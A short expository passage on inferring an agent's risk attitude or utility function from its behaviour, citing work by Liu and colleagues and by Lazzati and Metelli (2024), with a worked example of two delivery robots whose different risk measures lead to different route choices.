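Liu and colleagues proved that some question separates any two distortions unless one is a multiple of the other, but an agent may never face that question in its ordinary work. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, found a similar problem with utility functions, which an agent's behaviour only partly reveals. They recommend observing the agent in several environments. For example, delivery robots using CVaR at 0.4 and worst-of-three both take the long route when its reward is 7. If the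 reward were 6, the CVaR robot would take the short route, which it values at 6.25. The worst-of-three robot values the short route at 5.72, so it would still take the long one.
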